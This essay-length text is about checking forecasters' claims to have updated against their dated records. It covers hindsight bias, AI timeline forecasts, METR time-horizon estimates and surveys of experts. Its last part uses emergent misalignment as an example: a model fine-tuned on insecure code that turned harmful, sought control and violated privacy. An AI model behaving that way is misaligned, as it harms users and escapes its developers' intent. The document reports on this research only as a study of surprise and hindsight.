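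Outdated forecasts are most misleading on questions with a deadline. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a minister will resign within ten months, with the risk spread evenly. After five quiet months, the chance of a resignation in the remaining five is about 11%. A scandal then brings the forecaster back to 20%. The site shows 20% both before and after the scandal, so the news seems to have made no difference, though it roughly doubled the odds. Timing mattered to 92% of the questions in the tournament.

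The remedy is to treat forecasts older than perhaps two weeks as missing, and to encourage people to confirm forecasts they still hold. About 19% of the forecasts in the tournament were confirmations, in which the person re-entered the same number. Frequent confirmers were slightly less accurate than others, but a confirmation shows the checker that the person still held the same belief on that date.

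People may also publish numbers they don't believe. In Baley and Turén's model, forecasters have strategic reasons to consider the consensus as well as their own information. Tournaments discourage this with proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. If the Brier penalty is the squared error on the event alone, someone who believes 30% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% raises it to 0.25. The incentive to report honestly weakens when only the top few win prizes, since a forecaster who needs to stand out may do better with extreme numbers and luck. It disappears when nobody keeps score, as with most posts and interviews.

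Copying the crowd is harder to detect, and isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone who sees that a hundred others say 40% may have good reason to say 40% too. But their recorded update then reflects the crowd's reaction to the evidence, so counting it alongside the others counts the same reaction twice. Atanasov and colleagues avoided the problem by using forecasters who could not see one another's forecasts. On public platforms, a checker can compare timestamps, since a forecaster who moved before the crowd was not following it.

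### When the dates, questions or people do not match

Other news can arrive between two forecasts. If fuel prices jumped on 6 May, the journalist's move from 25% to 38% may have had little to do with the airline's results. Forecasts on a second question that the other news affects equally can help separate the two causes. If the journalist's forecast for a rival airline hardly moved over the same nine days, fuel is an unlikely explanation.

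A claimed update may also compare forecasts on two different questions. A person may forecast in one post that the airline will "file for court protection" and in a later one that it will "stop flying", and then describe the difference as an update. It is best to compare forecasts only on one question with fixed rules. When that is impossible, the forecasts sometimes still imply a minimum change. If the airline would have to file for protection before it stopped flying, then anyone who gives a 38% chance that it will stop must give at least 38% that it will file. If they earlier gave 25% for filing, their estimate has risen by at least 13 points. If they had instead given 25% for stopping and later 38% for filing, no such minimum would follow.

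The median of a crowd forecast can move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five people say 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, giving a median of 30%. If the two lowest lose interest and the site stops counting their old forecasts, the median of the other three is 60%. Dramatic news can easily move the median without anyone changing their mind too, since it attracts new forecasters, who may be the people who take the news most seriously. The solution is to recalculate the median using only people who made forecasts both before and after the news, but that requires individual forecasts, which sites don't always publish.

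### Forecasts that disappear and questions that stay open

Someone who forecast 10% in January and 40% in March can also delete whichever turns out to be embarrassing, and the remaining post will still have a genuine date. An outside archive helps if it copied the page before the deletion. A better safeguard is a complete list in which a gap would be visible, such as the full history of an account on a platform or a numbered series of hashes. Without one, a dated forecast can show that a person once held a view, but not that they held it consistently. Even a complete list doesn't prove that the person kept no other list elsewhere.

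Timestamped forecasts can check a claimed update just as well on a question that will not be settled for decades, if ever. Forecasts cannot be scored for accuracy while the question is open, but the check needs only the forecasts made before and after the evidence. The movement test also works on open questions, because it compares how much a forecast moved with how much its uncertainty fell over any period.

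Neither method can show whether the forecaster started with the right prior. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who weighed every signal correctly but began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%. With 100 series, the test flagged them 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a faultless forecaster. Accuracy on nearer questions that bear on the distant one gives some evidence about a forecaster's judgment, but predicting next year's events well is only weak evidence of having the right prior about the end of the century.

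## Do AI forecasters' claims to have updated on new models match their records?

Several AI forecasters have published enough dated forecasts for readers to check their later claims to have changed their minds. The forecasters can look up their old numbers before they write, and often do, so most of these checks don't test recall, unlike the test Tetlock gave his political experts.

Some AI forecasters have described their earlier views apparently from memory. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) imagined how AI would develop over the next five years. By 2025 much of it had come true, and a reader asked him in the comments whether he recalled how speculative it had seemed to him at the time. He remembered thinking it was less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and he remembered people he knew at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI telling him it seemed about right. Either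 hindsight bias or an accurate memory could produce this answer. Any messages from those insiders could show what they had thought, but not how speculative the story had felt to him.

When OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI recalled a much earlier forecast in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). He said that his doctoral supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt, had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He had predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a standard set of test problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Hindsight bias would have made him remember a higher number. But a low number also makes the achievement sound greater, so readers might want to see the original forecast, which Steinhardt may still have.

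### A record that contains memories

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. Newspapers later misreported how the two men's views had changed. In response, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the two men's forecasts as far back as 2018 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each forecast is a median, the date by which the forecaster thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table below applies the shift of about 1.5 years towards earlier dates that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026.

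| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's recent claims match the list. In February 2025 he wrote that his median was 2028, "up from the 2027 it's been at since 2022". He had given 2027 in November 2023 (for a related milestone, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs), said much the same in February 2024, and repeated 2027 in January 2025. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. That is also right, but Lifland had helped to compile the list seven months earlier, so he may not have been relying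 on memory alone.

The older entries are less reliable because some of them are recollections. The list gives Kokotajlo a median of 2029 for August 2021, but its source is a later remark: "When I wrote this story, my AI timelines median was something like 2029." The same words appear in the entry for December 2022, so he probably wrote them more than a year after the story. His 2029 for early 2022 also comes from a recollection, in which he says he joined OpenAI at that time, though a different entry has him joining in late 2022. Lifland's 2060 for 2021 comes from a sentence that begins with "Before", which suggests that it is a recollection too. If hindsight bias affected these recollections, they are too close to what each man believed when he wrote them, and the shifts that followed were larger than the list shows.

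The earliest entries also involve conversions between questions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance, on Metaculus, that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and by early 2020 he gave 40%. Lifland and colleagues turned these into rough medians of 2070 and 2050. The median moved 20 years earlier, though the odds for 2040 rose only from 0.43 to 0.67, a factor of about 1.6. The next entry, from November 2020, gives 2030 as the date of a "point of no return", roughly the moment after which it is too late to reduce the risk from AI. That could come before AGI, so the drop from 2050 to 2030 overstates how much his AGI forecast changed.

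Newspapers made a similar mistake in January 2026. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared *AI 2027*'s most likely year with a result from the group's new forecasting model, run with median inputs. The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The model's website also showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters attributed those results to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months.

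Some of that delay can be explained by time passing without AGI. In January 2024 Kokotajlo's median was about three and a half years away. If he had thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each month, given that it had not arrived already, then two years without it would have left the median still three and a half years away, in mid-2029. He probably thought the monthly chance would rise, in which case waiting explains less of the delay. Still, a forecaster can honestly report having moved to later dates when the only evidence was that the event had not happened yet.

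### Reasons that people forget

The list also shows how quickly people can forget why they changed their minds. Lifland's median fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, the largest change in his record. He writes that he forgets exactly why, but guesses that AI had progressed faster than he expected, for example with GPT-4. He has also forgotten why he had moved to 2035 by mid-2024, though he thinks it was partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". If an interviewer had asked, he could easily have credited the whole change to a model release.

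Kokotajlo's later reasons are clearer, and few of them are model releases. He made all four changes between December 2024 and November 2025 at least partly in response to results or corrections from his team's own forecasting models. He said that an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic was the main reason he moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, but added that he probably found it convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". A dated forecast can show that he moved by a year, but not which of these caused the move.

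### New evidence or a lower bar?

The April 2026 update is a clearer case of people updating on new models. It forecasts a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the three months after the group published its forecasting model, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

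Their reasoning relies on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave these main reasons for their change:

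- they switched to METR's newer set of tasks;
- they added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February;
- they cut their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland;
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

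The last of these concerns the threshold AI has to reach, which Kokotajlo lowered, rather than how fast horizons are growing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the longest 80% horizon in April 2026 at about 1.5 hours. To estimate roughly how much the lower threshold mattered, we can assume that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate from there and that a year has 2,000 working hours.

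| Horizon needed | Time per doubling | Doublings needed | Months to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | 48 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | 42 |

The faster doubling time saves 18 months and the lower bar another six, a quarter of the total. If the bar comes down before the doubling time changes, it saves nearly nine months, or just over a third. The dates themselves are not comparable with Kokotajlo's, because his model allows growth to speed up as AI helps with its own development. In that case the last doublings would be the quickest, and skipping them would save less, so the lower bar probably explains under a third of his change. Lifland's forecast supports this. The update doesn't list any change to his bar, but his median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's. (He started further out, though, so faster doubling saved him more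 time.)

Whether the lower bar was a separate reason depends on what impressed Kokotajlo. If it was Opus 4.6's score on METR's tests, he used the same result twice, to estimate the growth rate and to reduce the distance left. If it was the model's usefulness in real work, beyond what its score suggested, he had extra evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues do mention such evidence, including the rapid growth in revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But they did not publish forecasts with and without each change, so readers can check only the combined effect.

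Even a statement about one's present view can be unreliable. In the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' update, one commenter placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After examining their numbers more closely, they reported that this wasn't accurate and that they were close to Lifland on both milestones. "My views aren't that stable on reflection", they wrote. Someone who recalled the first comment a year later would have a clear and sincere memory of a position the commenter had held only briefly.

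In the latest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI makes programming twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That points to about May 2028, close to his April forecast.

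Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave basically the same answer, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The group had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views".

The group described its August timelines as slightly shorter, but the question had also changed. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, and some forecasters had already been making that assumption. The new wording alone could make the date earlier for any who had not.

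The group's comparison of real progress with *AI 2027* has the same problem. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their August figure was 70% to 90%, but by then they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

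### When the evidence changes

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, soon after people began reacting to that estimate, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis and lowered the figure to about 12 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of a task:

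chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The method should have chosen the h and β that best fitted the results, but it also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If the slope β is 1, the curve reaches 50% at eight hours. If the penalty pushes β down to 0.8, that point moves to about 11.3 hours, although the result for two-hour tasks is the same. Strong models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their 50% point lies near the end of the data, where the estimate depends heavily on the slope. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less.

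For forecasters, the correction was small. With a doubling time of four months, the difference between 14.5 and 12 hours is about one month's progress. It is also small compared with the remaining uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks would have reduced the estimate to just over seven hours, and METR thought that allowing for errors in the estimated length of tasks might reduce it by 25% to 40%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger set of tasks in January, notes that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times. METR estimated the others.

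Correcting a forecast after a revision like this means redoing the update from the original probability. Suppose a forecaster gave a claim a 20% chance before the result, then treated the first estimate as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moved to 43%. They decide that the corrected estimate deserves a ratio of only 2.5, which should take them from 20% to 38%. But if they misremember their starting point as 30%, they get 52%, so they raise their forecast after learning that the evidence was weaker than they had thought. A dated record of the 20% would prevent this mistake.

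Anyone checking these claims should likewise use the evidence available when the claim was made. If a forecaster wrote on 25 February that Opus 4.6 had made them update, they were reacting to METR's estimate of 14.5 hours, and judging the size of their update against the revised figure of 12 would be unfair. The forecaster may also come to remember the estimate as 12 hours. METR's measurements may need further revision. In May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

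### Ajeya Cotra checks her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, records dated forecasts and later scores them. In December 2024 she was one of 421 people who answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). Reviewing the results, Cotra (2026) found that she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark and far too little revenue. She had forecast that the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue would be about $17 billion in December 2025, and it was about $30.5 billion.

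This was the opposite of a common view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. Cotra felt that she had made that more common mistake in previous years, but added that she had not registered clear predictions, "so it's hard to say".

Although the revenue figure was on record, she had to work out how she had arrived at it. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue rather than December's multiplied by twelve. That explanation fit well because total revenue for 2025 was close to $17 billion. Then she realized that she must have multiplied the survey's 2024 figure by a growth factor, in which case the misreading made no difference. She was still reconstructing her method when she wrote this, and the first explanation would have been hard to reject without the survey's 2024 figure.

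On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be too long to measure properly, probably around 40 hours or more. In early March, after METR had tested Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she thought the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She quoted her January numbers correctly. The change from 24 to 100 hours is about two doublings, or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

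She used the corrected figure of 12 hours but warned against taking it literally. She was convinced because, of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at over eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once by February, with ten months of the year left.

Cotra also concluded that her January forecast had been too low given what she knew then. METR had already reported that horizons had been doubling every 118 days since 2024. Continuing that trend from Opus 4.5, the best model in January, would have given about 43 hours by the end of the year, whereas the slower trend since 2019 gave about 16. The faster trend had been published, so she is right that the information was available, but it is less clear that she should have preferred that trend. She later recalled that several people whose views she respected had told her at the time that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish.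 Their comments are evidence that the answer was not obvious in January, and a forecaster who forgot them could more easily believe that it was.

Her published forecasts for fully automated AI research may not show every change in her view. In January she gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. After publication, other forecasters told her this was a bit high. In March she wrote that 10% felt "in the right ballpark again". The "again" suggests that her confidence had dipped in between, but both published figures are 10%.

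In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) scored ten tasks from her January post. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By 13 August, she judged that AI had done two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO. She thought it could probably also write a simple visual novel, and it seemed on course to make a short video. She could not tell whether it could organize a child's birthday party. AI had not yet done four of the harder tasks, including organizing a wedding. She estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

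The fifth of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and she at first decided that this prediction had clearly been wrong. Critics replied that AI could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She then called the result ambiguous, but thought AI had passed the test "in spirit", because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That may be true, but she wrote "write a paper" in January, and her account of what she had in mind relies on her memory.

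The wording of another forecast has changed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the January version requires a win rate in the video game *Slay the Spire 2* "comparable to a top player". The version quoted in August adds that this player has had 50 hours of play. Perhaps Cotra edited the original on her own website after it was copied to the Forum. AI had not met either version, so the change did not affect her score, but it might have if the result had been closer.

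### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano (2022) set out their forecasts the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, putting his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. In his original wording, reproduced on the prediction market Manifold's page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

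Yudkowsky's forecast of "above 16%" set only a lower limit, so after a gold medal he could have claimed that he had privately been at 50%. Christiano asked him to state a higher number in advance if he had one, so that Christiano could earn more credit if no AI won. Yudkowsky did not give one, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. A gold medal would then carry 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky, a difference of 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit.

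Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise it by less. He had first written that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight if an AI won, but he moved this to a footnote after readers objected, saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

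In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, usually the hardest. The gold medal, to which Christiano had given an 8% chance, therefore happened, while a solution to the hardest problem, to which he had given 4%, did not. He had promised a smaller update for this mixed result. A later comment on his post reports that the prediction market settled on "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result. The record is unusually complete on the settled question, but checking whether he kept the promise about transformative AI would take a forecast for 2040 dated after the medal.

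In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that the gold medal hardly mattered, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. This is compatible with Christiano's promise to update, because his starting point was February 2022, and Epoch AI was considering only what the medal added. Between February 2022 and July 2025, AI had improved enormously at mathematics, and Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal standard a year before the gold. Anyone who watched this should have done most of their updating before the medal. If they say "the IMO result changed my mind", a checker needs to know whether they mean the change since 2022 or the change that week.

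Christiano's post also shows how ambiguous "not surprised" can be. He wrote that he would not be surprised by a bronze or silver medal, and in the same post gave that outcome a probability of perhaps 20%.

### The same people, nine months apart

Individual forecasters who publish a lot are unusual, but the Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average expected levels.

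| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are recorded updates because the same people answered both times. Surveys with changing respondents, such as those AI Impacts has run among AI researchers, cannot show how individuals updated, and neither can a crowd's median.

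The institute concluded that experts and superforecasters had updated upward, and on average they had. But of the 264 who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a point. If moves of more than a point were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five. Much of the upward shift in the averages therefore came from small changes. An expert who says "we've all become more bullish" is describing the average, and may well have lowered their own forecast.

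The panel's forecasts of METR's results also show how quickly it can become unclear what evidence a forecast was based on. The institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, when the longest so far was 1.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts who answered in April did so without that evidence, but those who answered on 10 May may have had it. A fair check of how the result affected people's views would separate answers by date.

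The Forecasting Research Institute could test this panel's recall by adding one question to a later wave. It also holds forecasts from an older tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, some of them about AI benchmarks. Asking the participants to recall their answers to both settled and open questions would show whether they misremember open ones as much as settled ones.

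## Were AI safety results as predictable as they now seem?

Forecasting groups ask for predictions of benchmark scores before companies test new models, but they seldom do the same for safety experiments. Most readers learn a safety experiment's question and its result on the same day, when the paper is published. A reader who responds "That was obvious" is claiming to have held an expectation that nobody wrote down.

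Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, studied this response to ordinary scientific research. Public support for research was falling at the time, and psychologists were under pressure to show that their work was informative. Slovic and Fischhoff thought the public judged this by asking some version of "Did the results surprise me?" An observer who found a result highly predictable might conclude that the study was unnecessary.

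### Imagining a result and learning it

Participants in these experiments read how researchers had set up a study. Some then learned the study's first result, while others only imagined getting it. Those who had learned the result found it less surprising and judged it more likely to recur if researchers repeated the study.

Ordinary learning, as with the fifth ball from the urn, shouldn't produce this gap between the groups. A first result is evidence about a second, but the other participants were already supposing that the same result had occurred. Their answers were conditional forecasts, like those a forecaster can write down to commit to an update in advance. Someone who thinks a result would have a 60% chance of recurring if it occurred once should still think so after it does. The gap therefore suggests that people change their estimates more after a result than they would have expected.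 They may underestimate the strength of the evidence beforehand or overreact to it afterwards, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

Chen and colleagues repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's three experiments with 608 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, which also contains the successful replication of Fischhoff's 1975 experiment. They found an average d of 0.40, about the same as the average in Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis. Davis ran another replication, an online survey, for a doctorate (*The Psychology of Experimental Surprises*), but the archive entry describes the method and gives no result. The published record of one success in one attempt may therefore overstate how well the finding replicates.

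The design of that first experiment may also have widened the gap, because people who had not learned the result considered two opposite results, while people who had learned it considered only that one. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, point out that the original bias was smaller when both groups had considered two results than when both had considered one. Each of these comparisons takes one group from each of two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Slovic and Fischhoff also found that the bias shrank, but did not disappear, when they asked people who knew a result to explain how the study could have come out the other way.

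Munnich and colleagues tested the effect of this question on newer material. They described four published studies, including one on television and language delay in toddlers, to 112 online workers and later to 166 psychology students. One group explained why a result might occur, without knowing that it had. A second group learned the result and explained it, and a third read the result with an explanation provided. Everyone then explained how a different result could have occurred, and rated from 1 to 5 how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to replicate.

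The experiments showed little hindsight bias. Among the online workers, those who did not know the result reported the most surprise for all four studies, but the difference between groups was significant for only one. Among the students, the group that had read both the result and an explanation was slightly more surprised than the group that had read neither, for all four studies. The three groups' estimates of the chance of replication differed significantly in only one of eight comparisons.

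Munnich and colleagues suspect that having participants explain a different result removed the bias. Their experiments can't show this, because every participant gave such an explanation. The group that did not know the actual result had also just thought of reasons for it, which may have made it seem more likely to them too. The samples were also small. If the groups were equal in size, comparing two of them on one study would detect an effect of d = 0.40 only about 40% of the time among the online workers and 55% among the students.

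One fairly consistent finding from the experiments was that people who were more surprised by a result thought it less likely to replicate. This held in seven of the eight comparisons, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.52. A reader who forgets being surprised by a safety paper may therefore also lose a reason to wait for a second team to repeat the experiment.

### Results that arrive with an explanation

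Papers usually give a possible reason for a result along with the result itself, and the reason can make the result seem less surprising. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods. For each study they saw either the real result or its opposite, with or without an explanation. Results seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. Maguire and colleagues (2011) had people read about someone who overslept on an important day. Those who were told that a power cut had stopped the alarm found the oversleeping less surprising than those who had to think of a reason themselves.

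Emergent misalignment is a safety result that now has several explanations. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code, and it then behaved harmfully in response to a broad range of unrelated prompts.

Emergent misalignment can now seem a short step from what people already knew. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 showing that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. But the paper treats emergent misalignment as a distinct failure. A model that has lost its refusals helps a user who asks for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model misbehaves on subjects far from its training examples. Someone who remembers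 expecting fine-tuning to weaken safety may be remembering correctly and still not have expected emergent misalignment.

Later research makes the result seem even more natural. One team found a single direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that appeared to carry the misalignment. Adding that direction to a normal model caused up to 50% of its responses to be misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model got rid of the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects, but a reader who knows about this direction may feel that the original result had to happen.

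To apply Slovic and Fischhoff's question, suppose the fine-tuned model had written insecure code and otherwise behaved as before. Readers could easily have explained that too, since the training examples were all code and gave no cause for answers on other subjects to change. Both explanations sound reasonable, so the fact that the actual result is easy to explain now is poor evidence that anyone would have predicted it.

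It is harder to claim in hindsight to have predicted the details of emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models fine-tuned on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. One could ask people who say they saw emergent misalignment coming whether they had expected this difference, or any difference.

*Evaluating scientific research* (Hom and Van Nuland, 2019) suggests that students find a result more predictable in hindsight only if it agrees with what they already believed. If AI researchers are similar, only those who had long thought that safety training was fragile would say they had expected emergent misalignment. An informal poll taken after publication would then measure respondents' general views more than their foresight.

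People can also misremember in the other direction. *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs* (Bradon, 1996) describes a 1988 study by Verplanken and Pieters, who had asked people before the Chernobyl accident how likely a nuclear disaster was. Afterwards, the participants remembered giving a lower probability than they had. Bradon notes that the media had kept repeating the official view that nobody could have known. A safety paper that stresses how unexpected its findings were might similarly lead readers to remember expecting them less than they did, and so to overstate how much the paper changed their minds.

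Readers may misremember the experiment as well as their expectations. Bradon asked people to rate the quality of sampling procedures, and found that knowing the outcome influenced the ratings more than any other factor, including the features that determine whether a sample is reliable. Training in statistics did not prevent this, and when people described which factors mattered, they reported the opposite of how they had used them. In a final experiment, knowing the outcome also distorted participants' memories of their earlier ratings and of details such as the number of subjects. A reader who remembers a test of three models as a test of ten will think the evidence was stronger than it was, and may misjudge how much their beliefs should have changed even if they remember their prior correctly.

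### Asking before publication

The remedy is to collect predictions before people know the result. Before releasing their 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues had researchers rate a list of possible results. In 2023 Turner and colleagues asked LessWrong readers to predict the findings of an interpretability project, which studied how a neural network works internally. In both cases the results already existed but the respondents had not seen them, so there was no need for a forecasting tournament or a question that would take years to settle.

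The economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt argued in 2019 for systematically collecting predictions of research results, and the Social Science Prediction Platform does this for social science studies. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a finding is surprising could do the same by describing the experiment, asking for forecasts, and storing them with their dates before publishing the results.

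One weakness of such forecasts is the choice of results. A team that has just found something startling has more reason to run a survey than a team whose experiment went as expected. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff cites the statistician Persi Diaconis on a man who seemed to have psychic powers. The man succeeded partly because he never said in advance which result would count as surprising, and some coincidence is much more likely than a particular one. Similarly, if a field runs hundreds of experiments a year, a few will surprise everybody. A survey about one of those can show that this result was unexpected, but it is weak evidence about how predictable safety results are in general. To measure that, researchers would have to collect forecasts for every experiment in a series before knowing any of the results.

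Survey respondents may not represent the people who later claim to have known the result. They are volunteers, perhaps recruited through the team's contacts, and some may have heard rumours of it. If their answers are anonymous, the survey can show what the group expected, but nobody can check an individual's later claim against it. The organisers could ask respondents for permission to contact them again, and a year later ask each person to recall their answers, as in the Nixon study.

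A list of possible results can also suggest results that respondents would not have thought of. Suppose only 5 researchers in 100 would think of broad misalignment if asked what might happen when someone fine-tunes a model on insecure code. Shown the same possibility on a list, 40 might call it plausible. The second figure doesn't measure what the field expected, just as Fischhoff's four printed endings didn't measure what his students would have imagined on their own. It is better to ask an open question first and then show the list.

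The list should also contain false results as striking as the true one. If respondents give the true result an average probability of 30% and the false ones about the same, they could not tell which would happen, however sensible 30% may look once the paper is out. If they give the false ones 5%, they had some ability to predict the true result.

Individual readers can study the method of a safety paper and write down a forecast before reading the results. Fischhoff mentions a similar approach by the historian Douglas Freeman, who resolved not to know about later events while he worked on each period of Robert E. Lee's life. Fischhoff adds that this is somewhat naive, because many people know who surrendered at Appomattox. The titles and abstracts of safety papers often give away the result too, so a colleague may have to describe the experiment instead.

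### From an experiment to a view about catastrophe

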